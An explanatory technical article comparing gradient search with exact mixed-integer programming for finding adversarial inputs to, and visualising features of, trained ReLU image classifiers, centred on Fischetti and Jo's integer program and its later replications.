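# Exact optimisation and gradient search for adversarial inputs and feature visualisation

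## Gradient search and exact search over a trained network

A trained neural network that classifies images is a fixed mathematical function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Between the pixels and the scores are layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function. The most common nonlinear function today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does well on a set of examples. A researcher can then hold them fixed and search over the inputs instead.

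Some of these searches look for adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from a correctly classified input but receive a different label. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a husky that a standard image classifier labels a wallaby after a slight change to the pixels. Other searches are used for feature visualisation, in which researchers construct an input that activates a single unit inside the network as strongly as possible to learn what that unit detects.

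Finding adversarial inputs and visualising features are both optimisation problems over the input, and both are usually approached with the gradient, the list of derivatives showing how fast the quantity of interest changes with each pixel. Following the gradient takes little computation, even for large networks. But the search can stop at a local optimum, a point better than those immediately around it, without showing whether a better one exists elsewhere. Networks made of ReLUs and similar parts can also be searched exactly. The whole network can be written as part of a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver can then find the best input and prove that it is the best, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of units.

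### The two problems as formulas

Take an image x with m pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. For any other image x′, write s(x′) for the score of the class that is correct for x, and r(x′) for the highest score among the remaining classes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, pose the adversarial problem in two forms. The nearest misclassified input solves

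minimise d(x′, x) over x′ in [0, 1]ᵐ, subject to r(x′) > s(x′).

The optimal value is the minimum adversarial distortion of x. The fixed-budget form sets a perturbation budget ε in advance and needs only a yes or a no:

is there an x′ in [0, 1]ᵐ with d(x′, x) ≤ ε and r(x′) > s(x′)?

A network's adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The distance d is usually one of three norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is the Euclidean distance. Changing three pixels by 0.5 each gives a distance of 0.5 in L∞, 1.5 in L1 and about 0.87 in L2.

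A program that answers the fixed-budget question can also find the minimum distortion by binary search. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) do this by tracking a distance within which no adversarial example exists and the distance of the nearest one found so far. They test a value in between, update one of the two distances, and repeat until they differ by less than 0.001.

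Activation maximisation, the problem behind feature visualisation, is shorter to write:

maximise a(x) over x in [0, 1]ᵐ,

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit. Some constraint on x is necessary, because the activation of a unit can often grow without limit as the pixel values grow. The choice of constraint affects the picture. For a unit in the first layer, whose weighted sum is a plain linear function of the pixels, fixing the norm of x makes the best image a scaled copy of the unit's weights. Restricting each pixel to the range from 0 to 1 gives a pure black-and-white pattern instead, with 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative.

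Feature visualisation and the fixed-budget attack both maximise one output of a network over a simple region. Huchette and colleagues write the attack as maximising the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the correct class, over all images within the budget. If the maximum is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, no image within the budget scores higher for that wrong class than for the correct one.

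A network small enough to work by hand will serve for comparing the methods. It has a single input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs,

y₁ = ReLU(0.4 − x), y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.6), y₃ = ReLU(x − 0.8),

and its output is f(x) = y₁ + 3y₂ − 5y₃. The graph of f starts at 0.4 when x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.4, stays flat until x = 0.6, climbs to 0.6 at x = 0.8 and drops to 0.2 at x = 1. So the true maximum is 0.6, and there is a lesser peak of 0.4 at the left edge.

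### Searching with gradients

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits the idea of activation maximisation to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Their procedure starts with an image of random pixels, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It computes the gradient of a chosen unit's activation with respect to the pixels, moves the image a step in that direction, rescales it to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and repeats until the activation hardly rises. They fixed only the norm, so individual pixels could go outside the range from 0 to 1. When they enforced that range on handwritten digits, the results got worse.

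Erhan and colleagues knew that the problem is non-convex, so it may have several separate peaks. They therefore ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit and kept the best result. On networks trained on MNIST (a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits) and on small patches of natural images, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with nearly equal activations. This surprised them, and they concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units have close to a single peak. That is a fair reading, but nine starts are a weak test. Their agreement shows that one peak attracts most random starting points, and they would probably miss a higher peak that few starting points lead to.

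In the small network, gradient ascent on f with small steps from a uniformly random x has three possible outcomes. With probability 40%, the start is below 0.4, where the slope is −1, and the search moves left to x = 0, where f has a local maximum of 0.4. With probability 20%, the start is between 0.4 and 0.6, where the gradient is zero, and the search never moves. With probability 40%, the start is above 0.6, and the search reaches the true maximum at x = 0.8. Nine independent starts would all miss that maximum about 1% of the time (0.6 to the ninth power). If the search could reach the best peak from only 1% of the interval instead of 40%, nine starts would all miss it 91% of the time. For an image with hundreds of pixels, nobody knows in advance how large that share is.

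Flat stretches are a particular problem with ReLUs. When a ReLU is off, it also outputs zero at every nearby input, so a gradient search on that output has no slope to follow. This is probably part of the reason why Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, report that their preliminary gradient method often found no activation above zero. Erhan and colleagues did not face this problem, because their networks did not use ReLUs and they maximised the weighted sum entering the unit, before any nonlinear function.

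Attacks on classifiers climb a loss function, a number that grows as the network's answer for the correct class gets worse. Carlini and colleagues set out the three best-known methods. The fast gradient method takes a single step,

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))),

where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and clip returns every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. Only the sign of each derivative counts, so each pixel moves up or down by the full budget ε, which is the largest change that an L∞ budget permits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size. After every step it also pulls each pixel back to within ε of its original value, so that the running image never leaves the budget.

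The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) aims at the nearest-input form. The requirement that the network choose a target class t is all or nothing, which suits gradients badly, so the attack replaces it with a penalty:

minimise d(x, x′) + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, 0).

The penalty g shrinks as the score for class t approaches the highest score among the other classes, and it is zero once t's score equals or exceeds that. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. The original paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), develops versions for the L2, L∞ and L0 distances, the last of which counts the changed pixels.

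All three attacks are heuristic in the terminology of *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023), which reserves "exact" for attacks that solve the nearest-input problem to optimality. When a heuristic attack succeeds, it returns a misclassified image that anyone can check by running the network, and the image's distance from the original is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. When it fails, the network may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Carlini and colleagues recall that seven defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference had looked sound when tested against existing attacks but turned out to be vulnerable.

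The small network can reproduce the problem. Suppose it reports class B whenever f(x) ≥ 0.5 and class A otherwise, and take the input x = 0.2, where f is 0.2 and the class is A. The inputs of class B run from about 0.767 to 0.85, so the nearest one is at x ≈ 0.767, a distance of about 0.567. A search that tries to raise f from x = 0.2 moves left, because the slope there is −1, and ends at x = 0 with f = 0.4. PGD ends there with a budget of 0.5, which is too small to reach class B, and also with a budget of 0.6, which is large enough. The CW attack also fails, whatever the value of c. If c is below 1, the distance term keeps the search at 0.2, and if c is above 1, the search moves to 0.

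### A network in linear pieces

A ReLU copies its input when that input is positive (on) and outputs zero otherwise (off). An input's activation pattern is the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off when the network processes it. For all inputs that share a pattern, the network only adds, copies and multiplies by constants, so its output is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. These inputs form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Huchette and colleagues describe the function a ReLU network computes as piecewise linear, with these regions as its pieces, and continuous where they meet.

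The gradient is constant inside a region, so it fully describes how the network's output changes there but contains no information about what happens beyond the region's edge.

It also suggests a crude exact method, which is to maximise the output separately for each pattern and keep the best result. With the pattern fixed, the maximisation is a linear program, a kind of problem that solvers handle efficiently even with many thousands of variables. The three ReLUs of the small network have 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns, but four linear programs would be enough because only four patterns occur: y₁ alone is on below 0.4, none is on between 0.4 and 0.6, y₂ alone is on between 0.6 and 0.8, and y₂ and y₃ are on above 0.8.

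The method becomes impractical as the network grows. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the worst case for n ReLUs as 2ⁿ linear subproblems. Many patterns may be empty, as in the small network, but far too many can still remain. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input and four ReLUs per layer whose output is a zigzag with four linear pieces after one layer, sixteen after two, and 4ᴸ after L layers. Ten such layers, with forty ReLUs in total, produce over a million pieces on the interval from 0 to 1, so a practical exact method has to rule out most pieces without visiting them.

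### Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

Linear constraints cannot express max(0, z) directly, because its graph has a bend. The remedy is to give each ReLU a binary variable a that records the side of the bend on which the unit lies. Suppose that the weighted sum z that enters the ReLU always lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng and colleagues replace y = max(0, z) with four inequalities, together with the requirement that a be 0 or 1:

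- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, this case is possible only when z ≥ 0, and y ≤ u holds automatically. When a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. Since y ≥ z, this case is possible only when z ≤ 0, and the last inequality, now y ≤ z − l, holds because z is never below l. At z = 0 both values of a are possible, and both give y = 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

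The limits l and u come from the range of the inputs. For x between 0 and 1, the sums that enter y₁ and y₂ each run from −0.6 to 0.4, and the sum that enters y₃ runs from −0.8 to 0.2. All three ReLUs are unstable, meaning each can be on or off, so each needs its binary variable. A ReLU needs no binary variable if its lower limit is zero or more, because it is stably on and reduces to y = z, or if its upper limit is zero or less, because it is stably off and reduces to y = 0. If x is restricted to within 0.1 of 0.2, all three ReLUs become stable (y₁ on, y₂ and y₃ off), and one linear program decides whether an adversarial example exists. Small budgets tend to be easier because they leave fewer ReLUs unstable.

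Max-pooling, a common operation in image networks, outputs the largest value, y, of several inputs v₁, …, vₖ. Its encoding uses one binary variable aᵢ per input, exactly one of which must equal 1. For every i, the constraints are y ≥ vᵢ and y ≤ vᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(Uᵢ − lᵢ), where lᵢ is the lower limit of vᵢ and Uᵢ is the highest upper limit among the other inputs. For the input with aᵢ = 1, the constraints give y = vᵢ, and y ≥ vⱼ for all the others ensures that vᵢ is the largest. For an input with aᵢ = 0, the extra term makes the upper constraint too loose to have any effect. Tjeng and colleagues also drop any input whose upper limit does not exceed the largest lower limit, since it cannot raise the maximum. The same encoding works for r(x′), the highest score among the wrong classes.

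The rest of a typical image classifier needs no binary variables. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, and so is batch normalisation after training. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. But it preserves the order of the scores, so the program can use the scores directly. Solvers accept ≥ but not >, so a tie counts as a misclassification unless the user requires a margin.

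Distances are also easy to add, because they need no whole-number variables. For L1, each pixel gets a variable dⱼ with −dⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ dⱼ, and the objective is to minimise the sum of the dⱼ. At the minimum, each dⱼ equals the absolute change in its pixel. For L∞, all the pixels share a single variable d, which is minimised. A fixed L∞ limit of ε requires only −ε ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ ε. L2 makes the objective quadratic. This is a modest advantage over some other exact tools. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex, a solver that treats ReLUs as a constraint type of its own, and expressed the absolute value of v as ReLU(2v) − v. An L1 distance on MNIST therefore added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and slowed the search.

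### Relaxation, branching and proof

If a can take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1, the problem becomes a linear program, called the LP relaxation of the original problem. Every real input still satisfies its constraints, but so do some combinations of values that the network could never produce. The maximum of the relaxation is therefore at least as high as the true maximum, and it is quick to compute.

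For a single ReLU the relaxation has a simple shape. Eliminating a from the four inequalities leaves y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three constraints, plotted against z, enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU, and its upper side is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

In the small network the upper sides are y₁ ≤ 0.4(1 − x) and y₂ ≤ 0.4x. Because y₃ has a negative weight in the output, the relaxed output is largest when y₃ takes its smallest allowed value, max(0, x − 0.8). The relaxed output is therefore at most 0.4 + 0.8x − 5·max(0, x − 0.8), which peaks at 1.04 when x = 0.8. At that point y₁ = 0.08 and y₂ = 0.32 in the relaxation, whereas the network computes 0 and 0.2. Huchette and colleagues point out that when a ReLU has a one-dimensional input, as here, no encoding of a single unit can be tighter than this one. The excess comes from combining several units.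 When a ReLU has many inputs, the relaxation is looser than necessary even for a single unit.

Running the network at x = 0.8 gives f = 0.6. So after one linear program, the solver has an input that attains 0.6 and a proof that the maximum of f is at most 1.04. The difference, 0.44, is the optimality gap. Branch and bound closes this gap by splitting the problem into cases, here y₂ off and y₂ on, and computing a bound for each.

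| Case | Upper bound on f | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No ReLU fixed | 1.04 | Split on y₂ |
| y₂ off, so x ≤ 0.6 | 0.4 | Discard: 0.6 is already in hand |
| y₂ on, so x ≥ 0.6, with the old limits for y₁ | 0.68 | Still open |
| y₂ on, with y₁ shown to be off | 0.6 | Bound equals best value: optimum proved |

When y₂ is on, it equals x − 0.6 exactly, and the relaxed output at x = 0.8 is 0.08 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.68. The 0.08 is the relaxation's overestimate of y₁. But x ≥ 0.6 makes 0.4 − x negative, so y₁ must be off, and the bound drops to 0.6. A solver that does not make this deduction could reach the same bound by splitting on y₁, because the "on" case requires x ≤ 0.4, which contradicts x ≥ 0.6, and the "off" case gives 0.6.

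Branch and bound searches for the nearest input of class B in the same way. In the relaxation, x = 0.2 itself seems to qualify because the relaxed output there can reach 0.56, so the first lower bound on the distance is zero, which is uninformative. With y₂ off, the output cannot exceed 0.4 and the case is infeasible. With y₂ on and y₁ therefore off, the condition is 3(x − 0.6) ≥ 0.5, so the nearest qualifying input is x ≈ 0.767. Gradient ascent from 0.2 never reached this point, but branch and bound finds it and proves that no closer one exists.

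The tightness of the relaxation depends heavily on the limits l and u. In the fixed-budget question for x = 0.2 with ε = 0.5, the input lies between 0 and 0.7. If the solver keeps the limits it derived for the full interval from 0 to 1, the relaxed output can reach 0.96, and the solver has to branch to settle the question. If it recomputes the limits for the smaller interval, y₃ becomes stably off, the triangles for y₁ and y₂ shrink, and the bound falls to 0.4. Because this is below 0.5, a single linear program proves that the network is robust at this input. Fischetti and Jo, like Tjeng and colleagues, put considerable effort into computing tight limits before the main search begins.

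Some verifiers use only the relaxation, without branching. Tjeng and colleagues call these incomplete, because their certificates are valid but they leave some robust inputs undecided. A complete verifier, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. Under a time limit, it also leaves some cases undecided. An unfinished maximisation still gives the best input found so far and, unlike an unfinished gradient search, a limit on how much better any other input could be. For an attack, only the sign of the optimum matters, so the solver can often stop early.

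The two approaches also combine easily. Fischetti and Jo observe that running any input through the network gives a feasible solution of the program. The end point of a gradient search can therefore serve as the solver's first solution. The better that solution is, the more cases the solver can discard at once.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Better branching is unlikely to remove the exponential running time altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex*, which introduced the solver of that name, that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, here by running the network once. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it, so that a fast general method for it would solve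 all of them quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof translates 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of n clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input xⱼ, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and its negation becomes 1 − xⱼ. If q is the sum of the three terms in a clause, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q) equals 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. The sum of these values over all clauses is n exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause.

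Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude those values. The gadget that Katz and colleagues give for this purpose also accepts an input of 0.5. The expression xⱼ − ReLU(2xⱼ − 1) fixes this, because it equals the smaller of xⱼ and 1 − xⱼ, which is zero only at 0 and 1. If this expression is subtracted from the total for every variable, the output reaches n if and only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses. The result then applies directly to activation maximisation, so deciding whether one unit can reach a given value is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer of ReLUs beneath it.

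Marro and Lombardi showed that the special case of an adversarial attack is no easier. For inputs stored with a fixed number of bits, as digital images are, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within an L∞ budget of a given input is NP-complete. The same holds for the other Lp norms and for attacks that aim at a particular class. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is itself a short proof that one exists, but researchers don't expect every robust input to have a short proof of robustness.

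These theorems concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs are translations of logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose them without regard to how likely such networks are to arise in practice. A network trained to read digits may be far easier, but only experiments on that network can show whether it is. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLUs and so about 10⁹⁰ conceivable activation patterns, more than any computer could list. They still proved several properties of these networks, because the solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search.

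## Fischetti and Jo's integer program for both tasks

In December 2017 Matteo Fischetti of the University of Padua and Jason Jo of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms circulated a preprint that used one integer program for both feature visualisation and adversarial examples. The journal version, *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization* (Fischetti and Jo, 2018), keeps the model and the main results and adds measurements of the computing time the preparation takes. Three other groups had proposed similar models at almost the same time, so Fischetti and Jo claim only the applications as new. One of their main aims was to find out whether a commercial solver could solve such programs, because constraints of this kind tend to be very hard for solvers to handle.

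### Indicator constraints

Their encoding gives each ReLU two variables that cannot be negative: its output y, and the amount s by which its weighted sum z falls below zero. The two are linked by z = y − s. If z is 2, the network computes y = 2 and s = 0. But y = 5 and s = 3 also satisfy the equation, so the program needs a rule that at least one of the two is zero. Adding y + s to the quantity being minimised would have that effect, but Fischetti and Jo reject this because it would also favour inputs that keep the weighted sums small. They use a binary variable a and two conditions instead:

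- if a = 0, then y ≤ 0
- if a = 1, then s ≤ 0

(Their binary variable has the opposite meaning, with 1 for off.) These are indicator constraints, which apply only when a binary variable has a given value. Modern solvers accept them directly and can convert them into y ≤ u·a and s ≤ −l·(1 − a), where l and u are the lower and upper limits of z. Since s = y − z, the result is the same as Tjeng and colleagues' encoding.

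The objective can be any weighted sum of unit outputs and binary variables. For feature visualisation, it is the output of one unit. For adversarial examples, it is the distance from the original image, and a few extra constraints force the network to give the wrong label. Both tasks use the same description of the network and the same limits l and u.

### Two small programs per unit

A solver can find limits on its own by passing the pixel ranges forward through the layers, but Fischetti and Jo found that these can be rather inaccurate. They compute better limits before the main search, starting with the first hidden layer. For each unit, they delete all later layers and all other units in the same layer, then solve the remaining program twice, once to maximise y and once to maximise s. They use the two maxima as that unit's limits, including in the programs for the next layer.

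The small network from the previous section shows the benefit of this. Suppose its output, f = y₁ + 3y₂ − 5y₃, feeds another ReLU. Passing ranges forward bounds y₁ and y₂ between 0 and 0.4 and y₃ between 0 and 0.2, and therefore f between −1 and 1.6. But f could reach 1.6 only if y₁ and y₂ were on together, and −1 only if y₃ were on while y₂ was off. No input produces either combination. The two small programs exclude both, and return 0.6 as the maximum of the new ReLU's output and 0 as the maximum of s. The new ReLU is therefore stably on, and the main program needs no binary variable for it.

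Each of these small programs is itself a MILP, so the ones for deep layers can take a long time to solve. If the solver stops early, its proven upper bound on the maximum is still a valid limit, though a looser one. The units of one layer do not depend on each other, so several computers can work on them at once. The limits depend only on the network and the permitted pixel range, which is always 0 to 1, so they hold for every image. Fischetti and Jo save them in a file and reuse them for every later problem on the same network.

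Reusing the limits has no drawback when an attack may change any pixel by any amount. When the attack has a small budget, recomputing the limits around each image makes them tighter and may be worth the time.

These limits also don't take into account the program's constraints on the network's output. In *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019), Grimstad and Andersson studied several procedures for tightening such limits that use bounds on the outputs as well as the inputs, and found that tightening can shorten solution times considerably. In an adversarial problem, such procedures could use the condition that the wrong label must win, because it restricts the outputs.

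### Any image is a feasible solution

Running any image through the network gives a feasible solution, because fixing the pixels also fixes the output of every unit. Fischetti and Jo contrast this with other programs that have indicator constraints, where finding any feasible solution can be hard. Fixing the binary variables first can leave no feasible solution, because there may be no image that produces the chosen activation pattern.

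The solver can therefore start from the result of a gradient search and improve it, for instance with local branching or proximity search, which both look for better solutions close to a known one. Fischetti and Jo proposed this combination in the preprint and added in the journal version that they had not investigated it.

For feature visualisation, the end point of any gradient search can serve as a starting solution, even if it is a poor one. The adversarial program also has a condition on the label, so the end point of an attack can serve only if the attack succeeded and meets any margin that the program requires. An ordinary image of the target digit could be used instead if the network recognises it clearly enough, although it would usually be far from the original.

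### The images that excite each unit most

For the visualisation experiment, Fischetti and Jo trained a network on the MNIST digits. It had three hidden layers of eight ReLUs each and an output layer of ten units, one per digit. After 50 passes through the training data, it classified 93.04% of the test images correctly. They then searched for the image that maximises each unit's activation. With bound tightening, the solver found each optimum and proved it optimal within a second, and often much faster. Without bound tightening, the solver was more than ten times slower.

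Fischetti and Jo show some of the optimal images and report that they contain no recognisable visual pattern, at least for this network. The solver proved that no image excites these units more, so a poor local optimum cannot explain the lack of a pattern.

Fischetti and Jo's remark that gradient ascent often found no activation above zero is weak evidence against gradient search. They used a preliminary implementation and didn't report the number of units or starting points, the step size or the activations reached. They also don't specify whether the search tried to maximise the output of the ReLU or, like that of Erhan and colleagues, the weighted sum before it. A proper test would have compared the best activation from many gradient runs with the proven maximum for each of the 24 hidden units. Computing those maxima took less than half a minute.

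### The nearest image with a chosen wrong label

Fischetti and Jo consider adversarial examples the more intriguing application. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and look for the closest image, in the L1 norm, that it assigns to a particular wrong digit. The wrong digit is the true one plus 5, modulo 10, so a 0 must become a 5 and a 6 must become a 1. They also require a clear win, in which the score of the wrong digit is at least 20% higher than every other score:

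score of target ≥ 1.2 × score of digit j, for each of the nine other digits j.

A ratio makes sense as a margin only if the scores are positive. In Fischetti and Jo's formulation, the last layer also consists of ReLUs, so no score can be negative, but all ten can be zero. An image with ten zero scores would satisfy the conditions without being classified as anything. A user could exclude such images by requiring the target's score to exceed some positive value.

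Many of the solutions fool the network by changing only two or three pixels. The L1 norm favours such solutions because it counts a given amount of change equally wherever it occurs. The smallest total change therefore usually comes from changing the most influential pixels as far as possible before changing any others. Fischetti and Jo note that the results look very different from the random noise that standard attacks add. Part of that difference probably comes from the norm, since an L∞ attack such as the fast gradient method changes nearly every pixel by the same small amount.

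A second version adds only the constraint dⱼ ≤ 0.2 for each pixel, so that no pixel can change by more than 0.2. The solver then has to spread the change over many more pixels. If the best unrestricted attack turns two pixels from black to white, for a total change of 2, the restricted attack needs at least ten pixels.

### Solving times with and without tightened bounds

For the timing experiment, Fischetti and Jo trained five networks, DNN1 to DNN5, with test accuracies between 93% and 96%. They computed adversarial examples for 100 training images per network, with no limit on how much a pixel could change. They used CPLEX 12.7, a commercial solver from IBM, on an ordinary four-core notebook and stopped each run after 300 seconds. The table compares the basic program, in which the solver derives its own limits, with the same program after bound tightening. The averages count unsolved runs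 as 300 seconds and exclude the time taken by tightening.

| Network | Units per hidden layer | Solved, basic | Solved, tightened | Average gap, basic | Average gap, tightened | Average time, basic | Average time, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN1 | 8, 8, 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| DNN2 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| DNN3 | 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64% | 100% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
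| DNN4 | 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24% | 98% | 38.1% | 0.7% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| DNN5 | 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7% | 67% | 71.8% | 11.4% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

Tightening cut the average number of cases in the branch-and-bound search for DNN3 from about 229,000 to 20,000. The difficulty depends on more than the number of ReLUs. Although DNN3 has slightly fewer hidden units than DNN2 (46 against 48), the basic program solved only 64% of the images for DNN3, compared with 97% for DNN2. DNN3's wider first layer may be the cause, since everything after the first layer of DNN2 depends on only eight numbers.

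When a run ends unsolved, the solver has usually found an adversarial example but has not proved that it is the nearest. For DNN5 with tightened bounds, the average gap across all images is 11.4%. Solved images have no gap, so the third that remained unsolved have an average gap of about 35%. For a typical unsolved image, the true minimum distance could be about a third smaller than the distance found.

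The journal version reports that tightening the limits took negligible time for the three smallest networks, but 1,112 seconds for DNN4 and 4,913 seconds for DNN5. Fischetti and Jo then stopped each of the small programs after one second and used the looser limits that resulted. This reduced the preparation for DNN5 to 73 seconds, and the solver still finished 57% of the images within the time limit, compared with 67% with the exact limits and 7% with none. The exact limits saved an average of only about 14 seconds per image, so it would take roughly 350 images to make up for the extra preparation time. Stopping the solver even earlier, before it had branched, gave almost the same results, so most of the benefit came from the quick early part of the computation.

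Accepting a solution within 1% of the optimum also helped somewhat. With one-second limits and an hour per image, the solver reached this accuracy for 89 of the 100 images on DNN5, in 511 seconds on average. The basic program reached it for only 19.

All five networks are tiny, with at most 70 hidden units. Fischetti and Jo also mention two larger ones, one with 104 hidden units (in layers of 30, 20, 10, 10, 10, 8, 8 and 8) and one with 186 (in layers of 50, 50, 50, 20, 8 and 8). Solving the integer programs for these networks took an hour or more. For such cases they recommend heuristics based on a restricted version of the program, but these do not prove that a solution is optimal.

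Fischetti and Jo did not run a gradient attack on the same 100 images. Their figures therefore measure how much computation a proof takes, but not how much closer the exact examples are to the original images than those a gradient attack would have found.

### Conditions that a plain gradient attack cannot enforce

Fischetti and Jo regard the freedom to add constraints as a key advantage over earlier attacks. The 20% margin takes nine linear inequalities, and the limit on each pixel takes one per pixel. They also mention limiting the number of changed pixels, which can be done with a binary variable vⱼ for each pixel, the constraint dⱼ ≤ vⱼ, and a limit on the sum of the vⱼ. This adds 784 binary variables to the program. Conditions on hidden units are just as easy to write. For example, fixing one binary variable restricts the search to adversarial examples that leave a particular unit off.

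A plain gradient attack such as PGD can enforce a condition only if it has a simple way to move an image back into the permitted region. For a limit on each pixel, the attack can clip the values. There is no similarly simple step for a condition on the network's output, so the attack must turn the condition into a penalty, which the search may not reduce to zero.

However, the Carlini-Wagner attack could express the same margin by multiplying the other scores by 1.2 in its penalty, and its L0 version already tries to change as few pixels as possible. Anyone can then check whether the image it returns meets the conditions. The solver's advantage is that, if it finishes, it can prove that no image meets all the conditions or that a given image is the nearest that does. When a penalty method finds nothing, its failure doesn't show whether the conditions are impossible to satisfy together or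 the search went badly.

### Later repetitions and tools

Two students at Erasmus University Rotterdam repeated the study in 2021. In *Retraining deep neural networks using mixed integer linear optimization*, Koot (2021) trained new networks with the same five layouts. He visualised several units and, like Fischetti and Jo, found no visual patterns. Tightening again greatly increased the share of DNN5 images that the solver finished within 300 seconds, from none to 29% with one-second limits and 45% with exact limits. The exact limits took almost three hours to compute.

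The two sets of results differ considerably in detail. With tightened bounds, DNN2 required about 1,200 branching cases on average in Koot's experiment and 11,900 in the original, while DNN5 was harder in Koot's. Networks with the same layout but different weights can evidently differ greatly in difficulty, though the software may explain some of the variation.

Koot also tested whether exact adversarial examples are useful for training. He added between 3,000 and 12,000 of them, with their correct labels, to the 60,000 training images and retrained DNN1. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example did not increase, and if anything fell slightly. He used only the smallest network and measured the distance on 100 images, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks.

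The other thesis, van Dijk (2021), *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, took up the suggestion to use a heuristic. Her method fixes all pixels but one at their current values and solves a small MILP for the best change to that pixel. It does this for each pixel in a chosen neighbourhood, applies a change according to a decision rule and repeats until the wrong digit has its 20% margin. She found that the method can come close to the optimum when it starts from a favourable solution. Like a gradient search, it makes local improvements and cannot prove that its result is the nearest adversarial example.

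In *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program*, Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo (2024) compared several ways of encoding a ReLU on the same adversarial task. They used a different commercial solver, Gurobi, and a single digit, a 4 that the network had to read as a 9. Their first network had the same hidden layers as DNN5, with 70 ReLUs. The encodings they could run all found the same minimum distance, 44.1, in about 4 to 22 seconds. Since no pixel can change by more than 1, at least 45 pixels must have changed, far more than the two or three that often sufficed for Fischetti and Jo. One image is not enough to tell whether the digit or the network accounts for the difference, or to rank encodings whose times differ by a few seconds.

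Their second network had 496 ReLUs, and the solver could not solve the problem within 30 minutes with any encoding. In five of the eight runs it found no adversarial example. In the other three it found examples at distances between 73 and 90, but its lower bound was still zero, so it had proved nothing about how close the nearest one might be. A successful gradient attack would at least have given the solver a solution to start from, as Fischetti and Jo had proposed.

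Aftabi and colleagues also tried a tighter encoding that describes each ReLU as exactly as linear constraints allow, but Gurobi had not finished building the program after more than an hour. This is unsurprising, because the encoding needs one constraint for every subset of a unit's inputs, or up to 2⁷⁸⁴ for a first-layer unit with 784 input pixels. The encoding is practical only if the solver adds constraints a few at a time, as they are needed, which Aftabi and colleagues did not test.

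Users no longer have to write these programs by hand. *PySCIPOPT-ML* (Turner, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source package that takes a network trained in a common machine-learning library and adds it to a program for SCIP, an open-source solver. The paper lists several similar packages, including OMLT and one from Gurobi. PySCIPOPT-ML offers the usual encoding with limits l and u and an alternative that needs no limits. The alternative keeps the variables y and s but replaces the indicator constraints with a rule that at most one of y and s may be non-zero, which the solver enforces by branching. The disadvantage is that the LP relaxation omits this rule.

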